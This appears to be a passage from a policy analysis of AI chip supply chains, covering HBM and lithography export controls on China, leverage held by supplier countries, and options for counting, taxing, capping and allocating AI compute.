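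Huawei's relative supply of memory grows more than sixfold, but its relative output only doubles, to about 1 percent of NVIDIA's. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of NVIDIA's.

Better lithography explains only part of NVIDIA's growing advantage per gigabyte. The gap in transistor density stays at about twofold for a single layer and rises to almost fourfold when NVIDIA starts stacking layers of logic. The rest comes from larger packages and better designs. Even so, the comparison suggests that controls on memory and lithography work best together. The HBM rule had its largest effect while Huawei had dies but no memory, and the lithography ban matters more once Chinese memory makers catch up. The ban also slows those memory makers, because the leading DRAM makers use EUV machines and CXMT can't buy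 any.

The lithography controls are weakest on DUV, where Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China some older machines that are good enough for 7-nanometre chips. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching restrictions six months after the United States, or never, and that Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. Grunewald and Akula want the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. A service ban would be harder to stockpile against than a sales ban, though a fab could still store spare parts.

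They also recommend announcing future controls with very little warning, even if that loses some allied support. That makes sense for components such as HBM, which buyers can stockpile before controls take effect. But allies are often the only sellers of chipmaking machines, so acting without them could simply shift sales to Tokyo Electron or ASML.

### Who gains leverage as the limit moves

An irreplaceable supplier can always threaten an embargo, but an embargo would also ruin its own sales. In a shortage, it can take the milder step of moving a small share of its output from one customer to another, and still sell everything.

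When memory is the limit, South Korea can shift AI compute between buyers by redirecting HBM. If HBM supports 65 gigawatts of new compute in 2027 and Korean companies make about five-sixths of that HBM, redirecting 5 percent of their output would move about 2.7 gigawatts to other buyers. If HBM were plentiful, the buyers who lost supply could replace it, and the decision would hardly matter. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could also redirect their own output. Micron is the only US company of the three, and it makes less than 2 percent of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS.

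Taiwan gains if wafers or packaging become the limit, since TSMC dominates both. New fabs in Arizona and Japan will put some of this capacity under other governments, but TSMC will still decide which customers get it. The Netherlands would have more influence if EUV machines became scarce around 2030. It already has some, because Washington exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from parts of the 2024 rules in exchange for controls imposed by their own governments.

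If power is the limit, leverage moves to the country where the data centres are. Utilities decide who connects first, states issue permits, and local voters can block a project. A single county has little influence because developers can build elsewhere, but a state with many sites, such as Texas, has more.

China has leverage of its own further up the chain. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, for an HHI of 9,804. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu explains why a cheap material can matter so much:

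percentage rise in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a tenfold increase in its price would barely make the chip more expensive. The danger is losing the supply entirely. According to Patel and colleagues, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States had to resume NVIDIA sales to China to restart rare earth shipments. A country planning to restrict a scarce input therefore has to consider which inputs the target could withhold in return.

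### Counting, taxing and capping compute

Governments may also want to regulate AI compute at home, or limit it by treaty. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute is unusually well suited to regulation because authorities can detect it, count it and deny it to particular users, and because few companies produce it. How well this works depends on the stage of the supply chain.

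| Stage | What authorities could count | Amount per gigawatt of Rubins | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Machines and hours of use | 3.5 machines for a year | The same machines print phone chips |
| Processor wafers | Wafers for each customer | 32,000 | Chips from SMIC |
| Packaging | Finished packages | 26,000 wafers | New packaging companies and methods |
| HBM | Gigabytes shipped | 89 million | Accelerators with other memory |
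| Data centres | Megawatts drawn | 1,000 | Newer chips do more work per megawatt |

Packaging is probably the best place to count accelerators, because the dies become recognisable products there and TSMC packages most of them. HBM sales could provide a check, since the memory shipped should roughly match the memory in the accelerators that companies report. But the check would be coarse, because even 1 percent of 2027's HBM left unaccounted for would be enough for about 190,000 Rubin GPUs.

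A treaty that counted only HBM would cover nearly all of NVIDIA's AI compute but miss half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026. It would also give every designer a reason to switch to slower memory, as Huawei has done.

A tax on a scarce component would raise money without reducing compute very much. At $1,300 a stack, the HBM for a gigawatt of Rubins costs about $3.2 billion out of a total of roughly $60 billion, so a tax that doubled the price of HBM would add about 5 percent to the total. Memory makers might absorb much of the tax. If their factories are full and buyers are already paying as much as they are willing to, a worldwide tax would come out of the makers' profits and the same number of stacks would reach the market. If only one country imposed the tax, memory makers could sell elsewhere.

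Licensing is easiest where a company already needs permission. Exporters apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and data-centre developers apply for building permits and grid connections. A state could attach conditions to those permits, such as reporting how many accelerators a site contains. These conditions would apply to operators regardless of which chips they used, but a foreign government would learn nothing from them unless a treaty required the state to share its records.

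Caps are difficult mainly because their units go out of date. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so a cap on megawatts would allow compute to keep growing. A cap on the number of accelerators has the same problem. US export rules for finished chips avoid this by measuring processing performance. A treaty could do the same, but inspectors would then need to know which chips each site contains.

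Freezing the number of EUV machines would take years to have much effect. ASML's customers should have 315 to 365 machines by the end of 2026. It takes three and a half machines to print a gigawatt of AI chips a year, so if AI companies outbid everyone else, these machines could print 90 to 104 gigawatts a year. That is about twice what the industry is likely to install in 2027. Makers of phones and ordinary servers would run short of chips well before AI companies did.

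### Allocation as a form of control

During a shortage, suppliers already decide who gets compute, and they need neither a law nor a public explanation to do so. TSMC reportedly made such a decision when Google asked for more wafers. CSIS finds that the largest cloud companies get priority for HBM, and expects smaller companies, universities and even some governments to have less access to compute as a result.

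The same thing happens in China. TrendForce reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a small chip designer, gave ByteDance GPUs it had meant to use itself. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a single site, half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If Huawei fills that order first, its other customers may wait a long time.

Politicians and industry groups are trying to influence these decisions. Nine US industry associations have asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to ensure that existing memory capacity reaches makers of consumer products. Senator Bernie Moreno has urged the Commerce Department to press the three memory companies to put American demand for ordinary memory first. The companies reply that intervention could distort the market and make the shortage worse.

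These requests are about cars, phones and laptops, but granting them could also limit AI. HBM uses about a quarter of all DRAM wafers, so moving 1 percent of the world's DRAM wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM would cut HBM output by about 4 percent. If memory were the binding constraint in 2027, that would remove roughly 2.6 gigawatts of new AI compute. If power were the constraint, the same shift would give carmakers their memory without changing the number of working accelerators.
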